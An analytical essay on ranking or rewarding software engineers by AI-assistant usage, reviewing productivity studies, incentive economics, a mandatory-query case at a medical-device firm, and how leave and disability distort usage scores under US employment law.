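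Colleagues' use of the agent mattered even more. An engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high if over a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had recently used it as they were if none had. An engineer's usage figure can therefore be low partly because of their position in the organisation.

DX has also followed companies over time, which avoids comparing different kinds of developer. Noda reports in *AI and engineering velocity* that, across more than 400 companies, AI use rose by an average of 65% between November 2024 and February 2026, while median pull requests rose by 7.76%. This result is not strictly comparable with the finding that daily users merge 50% more, because a 65% rise in use does not turn every monthly user into a daily one, and something else may have held output back. But if frequent use were the main reason for that gap, such a large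 rise in use should have produced a larger rise in pull requests.

### Comparing engineers with themselves

Comparing each engineer's weeks of heavy assistant use with the same engineer's weeks of light use removes selection between people. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026) did this in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity* for 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025. They added up each person's Copilot suggestions, prompts and acceptances for each week and sorted the weeks into four levels. They also controlled for the time each person spent in code editors and web browsers, because a busy week can raise both Copilot use and output.

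| Copilot interactions in the week | Pull requests compared with the same engineer's weeks of no use |
|---|---|
| 1–41 | 21% more |
| 42–164 | 39% more |
| 165 or more | 41% more |

Heilman and colleagues then tested other explanations for the result. If engineers were simply more energetic in some weeks, their use of Copilot in Word or Teams should also have been associated with more pull requests, but it hardly was. If a team deadline had increased both Copilot use and pull requests, one engineer's Copilot use should have predicted teammates' pull requests, but that effect was only 1–2%. The gain was also largest for pull requests that changed seven or more files, so engineers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pull requests. It is still possible that in some weeks the tasks happened to suit Copilot and were also quick to finish. Only a randomised experiment could settle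 that, and Heilman and colleagues considered one impractical at a company where almost everyone already had the tool.

The study is good evidence that Copilot helped these engineers, but weaker support for a leaderboard that ranks engineers by usage. Nearly all of the gain came from moving from no use to moderate use. Weeks with 165 or more interactions had almost the same output as weeks with 42 to 164, so an employer who ranks regular users by volume is rewarding extra use that made little difference to output.

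The JetBrains result is consistent with this, because it mostly compares heavy agent use with lighter use. So is Murphy-Hill and colleagues' estimate that engineers who adopted command-line agents merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. That estimate measures the effect of starting to use such an agent.

### METR's trial and its follow-up

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, ran the randomised experiment that the Microsoft researchers could not. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each one. Because the developers defined the tasks beforehand, they could not appear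 faster by splitting up the work or writing longer code, as they can when researchers count pull requests or lines of code.

Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had predicted that AI would cut their time by 24%, and after the study they still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

The trial was small and tested experts on large, demanding projects they already knew very well. They mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's early-2025 models, and fewer than half had used Cursor before. The trial provides little evidence of what current agents do for an average engineer. It does show that a skilled developer can have good reasons not to use the assistant on some tasks, and a usage score would count that judgement against them.

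METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. METR (2026) reported that tasks now took the original developers 18% less time with AI, with a confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more. Tasks took the new recruits 4% less time with AI, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more, so neither result rules out no effect.

METR considers even these estimates unreliable because of selection effects in the experiment. Some developers declined to take part because they did not want to do half of their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One developer finished none of the tasks that barred AI. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long any single task had taken. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably deterred some people too. METR thinks AI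 was probably speeding developers up more by early 2026 than a year earlier, and that the trial missed the developers and tasks with the most to gain, but it can't say how large the gain was.

### What logs show and what developers report

The trial also raised doubts about relying on developers' self-reports. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, its own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group of how much AI had increased the value of their work. METR suspects that they had the earlier trial in mind, in which developers overestimated the time AI saved them by about 40 percentage points. An employer could take this as an argument for telemetry, since logs don't depend on developers' opinions of their own work.

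In *Evolving with AI*, Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared editor logs with survey answers. The logs came from 800 users of JetBrains' code editors and ran from October 2022 to October 2024. Half of them had used the built-in AI assistant every month since April 2024, and the other half had never used it. The survey covered 62 professional developers who used AI tools.

| | Logs: average change per month, AI users | Logs: average change per month, non-users | Survey of AI users |
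|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 587 more characters typed | 75 more | 82% felt more productive |
| Editing | 102 more deletions | 8 more | 44% edited their code more, 50% saw no change |
| Switching between windows | 6 more switches back to the editor | 8 fewer | 26% switched context more, 21% less, 53% saw no change |
| Debugging | No clear trend | 0.5 fewer sessions | 48% thought their code had improved |

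Surveyed developers said they were getting more done, but about half noticed no change in how they worked. The logs, however, show AI users typing, deleting and switching windows more every month. The logs are probably the better source on working habits. But the surveyed developers were not the ones in the logs, so the comparison cannot show that any particular person misjudged their own work.

The logs are no better than the survey at measuring output. Sergeyuk and colleagues used typed characters as a proxy for productivity, but they acknowledge that this covers only writing code. The extra deletions could mean that developers were polishing their code or discarding bad suggestions. The AI users were also more active in the editor overall, and some "non-users" may have relied on other AI tools. Sergeyuk and colleagues therefore say the differences between the groups may reflect the kind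 of developer who adopts AI early as well as the effect of AI.

Richer records, such as transcripts, help only a little. In an exploratory exercise (METR, 2026), a researcher at METR took 5,305 Claude Code transcripts from seven of the organization's technical staff in January 2026 and had a language model estimate how long each task would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. Dividing those estimates by the time people actually spent gave time savings factors of 1.5 to 13. The researcher treats this result as a soft upper limit and believes the true productivity gain is much lower. One likely reason is that people give agents work they would never have done by hand. In the JetBrains survey, 58% of the evaluations of coding agents mentioned such tasks. Transcripts at least show what the engineer was trying to do, whereas most employers' dashboards contain only counts.

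### From a correlation to a ranking

Suppose an employer picks two engineers at random and bets that the one who uses AI more also produces more. If both measures are normally distributed, the chance of winning depends only on the correlation between them, r.

Subtract one engineer's usage from the other's, and do the same with their output. These two differences also have a correlation of r, and the employer wins the bet when they have the same sign. On a suitably scaled graph, the pair of differences is a point that is equally likely to lie in any direction from the centre. The line that separates "uses more" from "uses less" crosses the line that separates "produces more" from "produces less" at an angle of arccos(r). The employer loses whenever the point falls in one of the two wedges between the lines, so the chance of winning is:

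P = 1 − arccos(r) ÷ 180°

With a correlation of 0.3, the angle is 72.5° and the chance is about 60%. Tossing a coin would give 50%.

| Correlation | Chance that the heavier user produces more |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.24 | 58% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.46 | 65% |
| 0.8 | 80% |
| 0.95 | 90% |

The second row uses the correlation that Ziegler and colleagues found between acceptance rates and how productive people felt. The fourth uses the JetBrains data, in which engineers' rankings by tokens and by commits had a correlation of 0.44, equivalent to about 0.46 here. Token counts are far from normally distributed because a few people use enormous amounts. But only the order matters for the bet, so the result holds if a transformation such as taking logarithms makes the two measures jointly normal. An employer would need a correlation of about 0.95 to be right nine times out of ten.

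A weak correlation between usage and output can look impressive in a chart of averages, so it is easy to draw wrong conclusions about individuals from group data. If the correlation is 0.3 in a company of 1,000 engineers, the average output of the heavier-using half will be almost half a standard deviation above that of the lighter-using half. With 500 people in each half, a gap that large would almost never arise by chance, and a vendor could fairly present it as a solid finding. But output varies so much within each half that knowing which half an engineer is in does little to predict that engineer's output.

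Usage data would misidentify many engineers even if an employer acted only on extreme cases. Suppose a company with 1,000 engineers wants to lay off the 100 least productive and picks the 100 who use AI least. About 22 of those picked will be among the 100 least productive, compared with 10 if the company had chosen at random, and about 29 will have above-average output. This accuracy may be good enough for deciding whom to offer training, where a mistake wastes someone's afternoon, but a mistaken layoff means that someone loses their job.

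Strong evidence that AI helps engineers would be a reason to give them the tools, but it would not make usage a much better predictor of an individual engineer's output. Suppose that an agent makes everyone who uses it 24% more productive, as Murphy-Hill and colleagues estimate for the average adopter, and that about two thirds of engineers would otherwise produce between half and twice the typical amount. If one of two randomly chosen engineers uses the agent and the other does not, the user will produce more only about 59% of the time, because the differences between engineers are much larger than the effect of the tool.

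The JetBrains correlation also concerns commits, which an employer can count without token data. Token counts would be useful only as a stand-in for something harder to observe, such as the lasting value of an engineer's work. None of these studies measured that value, so an employer that judges engineers by token counts has to guess how closely the two are related. If the correlation between commits and lasting value were 0.6, and tokens were related to value only through commits, the correlation between tokens and value would be about 0.28 (0.46 × 0.6). The true figure could be higher, because agents also help with research and planning that never becomes a commit, or lower, because some of the extra commits may be poor.

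## What engineers do when AI use is rewarded

The JetBrains engineers had no token target. An employer that rewards AI use gives engineers a reason to use more tokens than they need. The employer's third premise is that usage figures stay informative despite this incentive.

### Rewarding one thing and hoping for another

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant, *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The better-known version, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern (Parker, Parsons and Azevedo, *Goodhart's Law*). Goodhart's own wording fits the employer's case more closely, because the employer relies on the regularity that engineers who use more tokens also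 tend to commit more code. His phrase "tend to" leaves open how fast and how far such a regularity will collapse.

Padding could weaken the link between token use and output in the JetBrains data. Tokens and commits had a correlation of about 0.46, so in a random pair of engineers, the heavier user also committed more about 65% of the time. Suppose a target leads engineers to add padding that is unrelated to their output and varies as much between people as real use does. By a rough calculation, the correlation would fall to about 0.33 (0.46 ÷ √2) and the 65% to about 61%. Both would fall further if the engineers with the least output padded the most, which is plausible because they have the most to gain from looking busy.

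Steven Kerr, a management scholar, described the underlying mistake in the title of a 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, retells the argument with newer cases. Sears paid its car mechanics based on the profit from repairs that customers authorized, and mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary repairs. Dun & Bradstreet, which sells credit reports, paid salespeople commission only if a customer bought a larger subscription than the year before. The company later faced lawsuits alleging that salespeople had overstated customers' past usage to sell them larger subscriptions.

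Kerr blamed two habits in particular, a fascination with "objective" criteria and too much emphasis on behaviour that is easy to see. Token dashboards encourage both by giving managers a single number for each engineer and by showing prompting but little of the time engineers spend thinking about the agent's code.

Rewarding a measured quantity sometimes works. Gibbons cites a firm that installs car windshields, where output rose after the firm switched from salaries to payment per windshield. People worked harder, and the firm attracted and kept workers who did well under the new scheme. A supervisor can easily check whether a windshield installation is finished, but Gibbons notes that not all jobs are so narrow or so easy to monitor.

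### Jobs with several tasks

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal—Agent Analyses*, showed that when a job has several tasks, paying for one also changes how much attention the worker gives the others. Their leading example is the proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expect teachers to work harder, while opponents expect them to drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking.

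Because the employer can't measure creative thinking, it can't balance the two tasks by rewarding both. It can protect creative thinking only by paying less for the measured task. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the harder it is to measure the competing tasks, the weaker the incentive for the measurable task should be. In some cases a fixed wage is best, even when the measure is good and workers respond strongly to pay.

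Suppose a salaried engineer divides a 40-hour week between useful work, such as design and careful review, and extra AI use. An hour of useful work is worth 1 to the employer and adds 0.1 to the usage figure, while an hour of extra AI use is worth 0.2 and adds 1. Moving one hour from useful work to extra AI use raises the figure by 0.9 and reduces the value of the engineer's work by 0.8. Any usage bonus large enough to change how this engineer spends the week therefore makes the week less valuable to the employer. The example assumes that the engineer would have spent the hours well without a bonus, out of professional pride or because colleagues would notice. If that is wrong, a fixed salary has drawbacks too.

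Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest dividing the work, so that one person does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest for a steadier wage. For example, a publisher can pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary. This division is hard to make with coding assistants, because the engineer who prompts an agent usually also has to judge its output.

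### A bonus for AI use, worked through

Economists can also calculate the loss from a poor measure. *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion, which is how far it steers effort away from what the employer values, and its risk, which is how much it varies for reasons the worker can't control. Gibbons gives a simplified version with two tasks and no risk aversion. In the example below, which uses invented numbers, e₁ is an engineer's effort on useful work and e₂ is effort on metered AI use, meaning use that raises the dashboard figure.

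value to the employer = e₁ + 0.2e₂

usage figure = 0.1e₁ + e₂

cost to the engineer = ½(e₁² + e₂²)

pay = salary + b × usage figure

Useful work is therefore worth five times as much as the same effort on metered use, but it raises the usage figure only a tenth as much. Because the cost terms are squared, each extra unit of effort is more tiring than the one before. The bonus rate, b, is what the employer pays for each point on the usage figure.

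The engineer adds effort to a task until the next unit costs as much as it pays. With this cost formula, the cost of the next unit roughly equals the number of units already spent. Another unit of useful work pays 0.1b and another unit of metered use pays b, so the engineer stops at e₁ = 0.1b and e₂ = b. The engineer therefore puts ten times as much effort into metered use as into useful work, whatever the bonus rate.

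To find out what the employer and the engineer gain together, subtract the cost of the effort from its value. Salary and bonus drop out, because they only move money from one to the other. The value is 0.1b + 0.2b, or 0.3b. The cost is ½(0.01b² + b²), or 0.505b². The joint gain, called the surplus, is therefore:

surplus = 0.3b − 0.505b²

A small bonus helps because it prompts some effort at little cost. As the bonus rate b grows, the cost rises with the square of b and eventually exceeds the value. The surplus is largest when b is 0.3 ÷ 1.01, or about 0.30, and any rate above about 0.59 produces a smaller surplus than no bonus.

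| | Useful work | Metered AI use | Value | Cost | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effort aimed directly at value | 1 | 0.2 | 1.04 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Best bonus rate (0.30) | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 0.045 | 0.045 |
| Bonus rate of 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.505 | −0.205 |

The first row shows the ideal, in which the engineer weighs each unit of effort against its value to the employer rather than its effect on the dashboard. Even the best bonus on the usage figure achieves less than 9% of the ideal surplus. A larger bonus doesn't close the gap, because it still steers effort toward the wrong work. Gibbons pictures the two sets of weights, (1, 0.2) for value and (0.1, 1) for the usage figure, as arrows on a graph. When the arrows point the same way, a bonus can achieve the full surplus. The best bonus achieves a share equal to the squared cosine of the angle between them. Here the angle is about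 73°, so the share is 0.086.

Gibbons concludes from Baker's work that a measure is worth paying for if the bonus makes people do valuable things, which is different from the measure being correlated with value. This bears on the employer's second and third premises. A busy week can raise both an engineer's token use and their commits, for example, so the two would be correlated even if extra tokens achieved nothing. The JetBrains correlation therefore can't show whether a bonus on tokens would produce more good code.

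The result depends heavily on the value of metered use. If extra AI use were worth 0.8 instead of 0.2, the best bonus rate would be about 0.89 and the surplus would be 0.40, almost half of the possible 0.82. Both 0.2 and 0.8 may be realistic at different stages. The Microsoft engineers whom Heilman and colleagues followed merged far more pull requests in weeks of moderate Copilot use than in weeks of none, but hardly any more in their heaviest weeks.

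Two simplifications in the example make the bonus look better than it should. The engineer does nothing without a bonus, so even badly aimed effort counts as a gain. And, as Gibbons points out about his own version, more effort on one task doesn't make the other more tiring. Real engineers have limited hours, which is the case Holmstrom and Milgrom worried about.

### A rule of 200 queries a month

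A minimum-use rule works differently from a bonus on every token. Gibbons notes that a worker whose pay depends on passing a threshold has no reason to continue after passing it. This pattern appears in the AI assistant logs of a Chinese medical-device company that Gong and colleagues studied.

In March 2025, the company gave about 5,000 staff access to an assistant that answered questions from the company's technical documents, customer records and regulatory files. A minimum of 200 queries a month took effect on March 31. The first failure to meet it brought a formal warning, and repeated failures brought a fine of 200 yuan, about 2% of average monthly pay. But the threshold for a warning was 180 queries, according to *The Double-Edged Sword of Mandatory AI Adoption* (Gong, Li and Pu, 2026).

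The rule got many staff to try the tool. The share who had ever sent a query tripled in April, to 46%, and reached 59.1% by the end of June. The other two fifths or so had still not sent one, despite the fine. Every branch got the rule at once, so there is no comparison group, but it's hard to see what else would have tripled the share in a month.

Most engineers who did use the assistant aimed for 200 queries a month. In any month, 12% of active users sent exactly 200 and 95% sent no more than 220. They also sent more queries near the end of the month, when each of the last few working days accounted for 7–8% of the total, compared with about 3% for each working day in the first half.

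Gong and colleagues could read the queries. They counted a query as low quality if it repeated, word for word, one the same employee had made earlier that month, or if a language model judged it personal or unrelated to work. On a sample of 1,000 queries, the model's labels agreed closely with those of three human readers. By this test, 31% of the queries under the 200-query rule were low quality. Some of the repeats may have been honest attempts to get a better answer, although repeats were concentrated near the monthly deadline. The test could also miss low-quality queries, because an employee could avoid the check for repeats by changing a single word, and a pointless question about work counted as work-related.

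The bunching undermines comparisons between employees as much as the junk questions do. A count that stops at about 200 for nearly everyone can show who complied, but not who found the assistant useful. Someone who asked 200 real questions had the same total as someone whose 200 included the same question pasted 60 times.

The employer's answer to gaming was that managers can spot it because the logs show what the AI was used for. At this company, headquarters reviewed neither usage nor query content. It learned that the target was a problem when branches complained that 200 queries took too long, and it then changed the target. To check what engineers used the AI for, an employer would have to read their prompts, which Claude Code's export hides by default and the daily totals leave out.

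### What disappeared when the target fell

In July 2025, headquarters lowered the target to 100 queries, but it announced the change in a memo instead of a formal notice. Some branches treated the memo as binding and others waited for confirmation. Of the 42 branches in the main analysis, 19 switched in July, eight switched later in the year, and 15 were still enforcing the old target of 200 in December.

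This confusion created something close to an experiment. Gong and colleagues compared how each employee's behaviour changed after a branch switched with how behaviour changed over the same months in branches that still required 200. The branches that switched had been similar to the others beforehand, and neither their size nor their earlier AI use predicted when they would switch.

| Effect of the lower target, per employee per month | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
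|---|---|---|
| All queries | 28.7 fewer (a fall of 30%) | 16.9 to 42.9 fewer |
| Repeated or off-task queries | 26.0 fewer | 19.0 to 33.1 fewer |
| Other, work-related queries | 2.7 fewer | 14.2 fewer to 7.5 more |
| Sales (sales staff only) | 7% higher | 1% to 14% higher |

About 90% of the queries that disappeared were repeated or off-task, and the share of low-quality queries fell from 31% to 18%. Queries with the highest score for relevance to the person's job rose by 11.5 a month. Total queries fell, so the company would have recorded a setback if it had judged its programme by that measure.

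Employees responded in two ways that the average does not show. Those who had come close to 200 queries in at least one month under the old rule cut about 59 queries a month, including about 20 that the researchers had classed as work-related. Those 20 may have been useful questions that people stopped asking, or padding that looked like work. Everyone else sent about as many queries as before but replaced roughly 13 poor ones with 14 better ones. Staff who had tried the assistant before it became compulsory also cut their low-quality queries, so the old target had led even willing users to pad their query counts.

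The sales result is the most striking and the hardest to explain. It covers more than 500 salespeople in eight branches, and it holds up when the researchers leave out any one branch. But among these salespeople, 100 more low-quality queries in a month were associated with only about 2.5% lower sales. At that rate, the roughly 28 queries each person dropped would account for a rise of about 0.7%, a tenth of the estimated 7%. The rest may come from a smaller end-of-month rush, when salespeople also have deals to close, or from something else that changed in those branches. Gong and colleagues say they can't separate the possible channels with their data. The time people saved could more easily explain a 1% rise, the lower end of the interval, than a 7% rise.

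None of this evidence is about software engineers. The company's staff used a chat assistant, and most needed it only occasionally, so a target of 200 queries may have been further above their real needs than a token target is for a programmer. But engineers can pad their usage with much less effort. Each query took a person some time, whereas an agent can run overnight on a task nobody needs. DORA cites reports of developers who ran agents on nonsense projects to stay above their company's average, and employees at Amazon described something similar. These accounts show that some engineers pad their usage, but not how common it is, which could be measured at the medical-device company from its query logs.

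### Simulated employees told to use more tokens

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Token-Max to Outcome-Max*, studied coding directly, but with language models in place of people. One model played an employee who gives a task to a second model, the agent, and either accepts its answer or asks for more work. In the "token-max" condition, the simulated employee had instructions to keep the exchange going and be hard to satisfy. In the "outcome-max" condition, it had instructions to get a correct result at the lowest cost. Tests hidden from both models then checked whether the final answer was right.

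| Task | Solved, token-max | Solved, outcome-max | Tokens per task, token-max | Tokens per task, outcome-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs to real software | 48.8% | 48.2% | 21,100 | 9,400 |
| Short programs | 87.2% | 87.5% | 5,400 | 4,700 |
| School mathematics | 89.8% | 92.2% | 2,400 | 1,300 |
| Competition mathematics | 57.2% | 57.4% | 5,700 | 4,600 |

On software repairs, the token-max employees used more than twice as many tokens as the outcome-max employees and solved about the same share of tasks. But on the hardest repairs, those that would take a person an hour or more, they solved 39.8%, compared with 25.0% for the outcome-max employees. This comparison covers only a few tasks, but it shows that some of the extra tokens helped.

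Two pairs of attempts at the same change to xarray, a Python library for scientific data, illustrate both effects. In the first pair, each agent's first patch already worked. The outcome-max employee accepted it after 7,696 tokens, while the token-max employee asked for more tests, checks and documentation and ended with an equally correct patch after 33,602. In the second pair, both first patches were wrong. The outcome-max employee approved the faulty patch at 4,456 tokens. The token-max employee asked whether older code would still run, which led the agent to a correct patch at 30,901. The token-max employee's total was therefore about the same whether the extra work was unnecessary or fixed a bug.

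The gap grew when the models acting as employee and agent could learn from earlier attempts by revising their written tactics between rounds. Token-max pairs then used about 263,000 tokens per task and solved 55.8% of tasks, while outcome-max pairs used 92,000 tokens and solved 63.0%. Xu and colleagues also simulated two firms of 12 employees each over five periods. One firm ranked employees by tokens used and the other by correct solutions per dollar of computing. After each period, both firms replaced their bottom three employees with slightly altered copies of their top three. The firm that ranked by tokens lost $13,242 and the other made $2,605, although both produced work of similar value.

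Those dollar figures depend on invented task values and on an assumed 15 minutes of supervision per attempt, at $80 an hour, with more minutes added as token use rose. Tokens were cheap at the prices the researchers used, so most of the first firm's loss comes from the assumption that longer exchanges take more of an employee's time. That assumption is reasonable for someone who reads every reply but wrong for someone who leaves an agent running.

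The simulation is weak evidence about how people respond to rewards. Its instructions told the simulated employees how to behave, so the results show the effects of tokenmaxxing, not whether a reward would cause it. Xu and colleagues also tried instructions that stated only the goal, without advice on when to continue or stop. Both groups then solved 37.5% of tasks and used almost the same number of tokens, about 183,000 and 175,000 per task. The estimated gain in efficiency from the outcome goal was 4.5%, with a confidence interval from a loss of 32% to a gain of 62%.

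Models simulating employees also lack most of what makes people game a measure or refuse to. They have no bills to pay and no colleagues who will have to review their code, and they can't get bored or feel ashamed of a silly prompt. They were also more decisive than people in real coding conversations and less likely to start with a vague request. Xu and colleagues call for tests with real users before anyone draws conclusions about workplaces.

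### Costs beyond wasted tokens

Padding that the engineer throws away wastes the employer's tokens and some time. Padding that ends up in pull requests wastes more, because somebody else has to read them. An engineer with a target for accepted lines or merged pull requests gains from each addition, but a reviewer who also has a target gains nothing from reading it carefully.

Holmstrom and Milgrom describe a similar problem in factories, where workers on piece rates may run shared machines too hard or neglect their upkeep because the damage is hard to measure. A company's code is a shared asset of this kind. DORA warns that developers under pressure to produce volume may accept poor AI-written code without rigorous review and leave technical debt, the accumulated shortcuts that make later changes slower. DORA considers this likely but has not measured it.

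The damage probably depends on which figure the employer rewards. In one of the simulations by Xu and colleagues, the token-max employees almost never approved anything (0.3% of attempts) and so approved no faulty work. The outcome-max employees approved 52% of attempts, including faulty work that made up 15.5% of all attempts. Engineers can use tokens to check code as well as write it, so a token target may waste money without lowering quality. A target for accepted edits or lines is more dangerous because the quickest way to meet it is to approve code without reading it.

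Rewards also give engineers reasons to withhold information. DORA has heard reports of developers who keep their best prompts and methods to themselves to stay ahead of colleagues, which defeats one purpose of a leaderboard. It also says that engineers face stress and burnout when they fear that a low count will hurt their reviews or get them replaced by AI. These engineers have little reason to report that a tool doesn't work on their code, although Amazon has asked its engineers for such reports.

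Checking for padding could lead engineers to hide it better. If an employer starts to search logs for repeated or silly prompts, an engineer who wants a higher count can ask an agent for another set of tests or a rewrite of the documentation, which a classifier would probably label as work. The log would then look cleaner, but the employer would have more unnecessary code. The employer could also overestimate how widely people rely on the tool, and companies use the same figures to decide how many licences to buy.

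### The case for a short push

DORA criticizes tokenmaxxing and concludes that the harms of a leaderboard largely outweigh the benefits, particularly if the figures encourage inefficient use. It also calls individual scores harmful. It still sees a case for a leaderboard when a team is starting to adopt AI tools. Adoption doesn't guarantee better results, but a team that never tries the tools can't benefit from them, and hesitant developers may experiment if it feels like a game. A ranking can also help managers find people who have found unusually good ways of working and could teach others.

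The medical-device company provides better evidence for pushing employees to use AI than any leaderboard does. Voluntary use had stalled, although Gong and colleagues report in their case note that the assistant could cut days of market research to minutes and raise the response rate to sales emails from 30% to 55%. The full study argues that such a company can't easily reward good use because it can't see what each use is worth, so it rewards something it can count. On this view, the company accepts some gaming to get people to try the tool, and it can adjust the target once it sees how they respond. When branches lowered the target, first-time use showed no sign of falling and rose briefly.

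The worked example suggests why such a push should be short. Suppose extra AI use is worth 0.8 while an engineer is learning and 0.2 once they know the tool. At first, a bonus rate of 0.89 gives the highest surplus, 0.40. If the employer keeps that rate afterwards, the surplus becomes a loss of 0.13. Companies may find it hard to stop on time, because the usage figure will still be rising.

The defence also doesn't fully support the employer's third premise. A yes or no is enough to record whether someone has tried the assistant, but rating or ranking engineers requires differences in use to mean something, and a target strong enough to change behaviour removes much of that meaning. At the medical-device company, only 5% of active users exceeded the 200-query target by more than a tenth. After the target was cut to 100, 25% exceeded it by that margin, so the count again showed some difference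 between people who wanted the assistant and people who used it only because they had to.

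## Medical leave, disability and unequal scores

An engineer on medical leave sends no prompts, so a low usage total can reflect an illness that nobody entered into the system. This weakens the employer's fourth premise, that usage data measure all workers equally. The total can become a proxy for illness, meaning a figure that stands in for it, and an employer can act on a proxy without knowing it.

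### Twelve weeks of leave

Suppose engineers A and B each use 10 million tokens in every week they work, and their employer reviews them over 26 weeks. A works all 26 weeks, while B has a baby, takes 12 weeks' leave and works the other 14.

| | A | B | B as a share of A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total tokens | 260 million | 140 million | 54% |
| Tokens per week worked | 10 million | 10 million | 100% |
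| Active weeks ÷ 26 | 100% | 54% | 54% |
| Active weeks ÷ weeks worked | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Dividing by weeks worked removes the difference in tokens. If the employer also scores how regularly people use AI, it has to correct that score separately, because B was active in only 14 of the 26 weeks. An adoption score that gave equal weight to corrected tokens and uncorrected active weeks would still give B 77% of A's score. According to the law firm Holland & Hart, one plaintiff in a lawsuit against Meta alleges that her AI-adoption score fell because the system treated her leave as a gap instead of removing it from the measurement period.

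How far B falls in a ranking depends on how much engineers' totals vary. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 engineers took 12 weeks' leave, and the logarithms of everyone's totals would otherwise follow a normal distribution, with the 90th-percentile total ten times the 10th. If the company lays off the 100 engineers with the lowest totals, it will pick about 13 of the 50 who took leave (26%) and 87 of the other 950 (9%), so taking leave almost triples an engineer's risk. If the 90th percentile were 40 times the 10th, leave would still roughly double the risk.

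Even tokens per week worked can mislead when AI use is rising. Suppose everyone's weekly use climbs steadily from 6 million to 14 million tokens over 26 weeks. Engineers who work throughout average 10 million, but one who goes on leave after week 14 averages 8.1 million, and one who takes the first 12 weeks off averages 11.9 million. Both used as much as their colleagues in every week they worked, so a fair comparison has to cover the same weeks for everyone. It should probably also leave out the days before and after a long leave, which people spend handing over work and catching up.

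### Part-time, disabled and senior engineers

An engineer who works three days a week will have about 60% of the total queries of a full-time colleague with the same daily use. A fixed minimum is harder on part-time staff than a ranking by daily use would be. Under a rule of 200 queries a month, like the one at the Chinese medical-device company, someone who works 20 days needs 10 queries a day and someone who works 12 days needs about 17.

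Disability can raise or lower an engineer's figures. An engineer with an injured wrist may have an agent do nearly all the typing and end up near the top of a token ranking. A blind engineer who uses a screen reader to hear the text on the screen may switch off inline suggestions because they interrupt. If that engineer also copies code with keyboard shortcuts, Copilot will count no acceptances. An engineer with a chronic illness may have weeks of normal use and weeks of almost none. The size of these differences across the profession is unknown.

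Some engineers have low figures because of their assignments. Those who spend their time on design or mentoring leave few records, and those on a defence project may be forbidden to send code to an outside model, in which case a total of zero means they followed the rules. Ranking either group last is unfair, but in the United States it is usually lawful unless these assignments go disproportionately to a protected group.

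Age may be one such case, because the senior engineers in DX's data did more of the mentoring and used AI less. Seniority tends to rise with age, and federal law protects workers from age discrimination once they turn 40. DX's finding is about job level, so it suggests an age gap but doesn't measure one.

The evidence on sex is better, but it comes from a wider group of occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard surveyed Danish workers in 11 occupations, including software development, and linked the answers to official records (*The Unequal Adoption of ChatGPT Exacerbates Existing Inequalities among Workers*). Younger and less experienced workers were more likely to have used ChatGPT for their jobs, and women were less likely than men. The survey is several years old and concerns a chatbot that people chose to use, so the gap between men and women could be much smaller among engineers whose employers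 supply coding assistants. An employer can check this in its own data before it ties any reward to usage figures.

### How US law treats a neutral measure

American law recognizes two main kinds of discrimination at work. Disparate treatment means deliberately treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means using a neutral-looking practice that harms a protected group more than others and that the employer can't justify. The Supreme Court recognized disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which a power company required a high-school diploma and passing test scores for jobs that people without them were already doing well.

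Title VII of the Civil Rights Act covers race, colour, religion, sex (including pregnancy) and national origin. In 1991 Congress set out how a disparate-impact case under it proceeds:

1. The worker identifies a practice and shows that it causes a disparity.
2. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. Even if the employer succeeds, the worker can win by pointing to an alternative that would serve the employer as well with less impact, and that the employer refuses to adopt.

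An employer that selected engineers by total tokens would have trouble at the second and third steps. Its best evidence that token use is job-related would be something like the weak link between tokens and commits at JetBrains. An obvious and easy alternative would be to divide each engineer's tokens by the number of weeks they worked, using the same period for everyone.

The Americans with Disabilities Act gives disabled workers further protection. An employer may not use selection criteria that screen out disabled people unless the criteria are job-related, and it must make reasonable accommodations, such as excusing someone from a tool that doesn't work with a screen reader. Since 2023, the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act has also required employers to accommodate pregnancy and childbirth.

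The Family and Medical Leave Act is the most direct protection for people on leave. It lets eligible employees of firms with at least 50 staff take up to 12 weeks of unpaid leave a year for a serious illness, a new child or the care of a close relative. Labor Department rules bar employers from counting this leave as a negative factor in decisions such as promotion or discipline. Evidence that leave lowered an engineer's score, and that the score counted against them, could therefore be enough to support a claim without statistics about a group.

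Despite this protection, an employer may lay off someone on leave if it can show that the person would have lost the job anyway. It may also withhold a bonus from someone whose leave made them miss a set goal, such as a sales target, as long as it treats people on comparable kinds of leave the same way. An employer might therefore lawfully deny B a bonus that required 200 million tokens, but still break the law by using B's 140 million to choose B for a layoff.

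Workers increasingly have to enforce disparate-impact law themselves. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to give such cases the lowest possible priority. The order didn't change the statutes, so workers can still sue.

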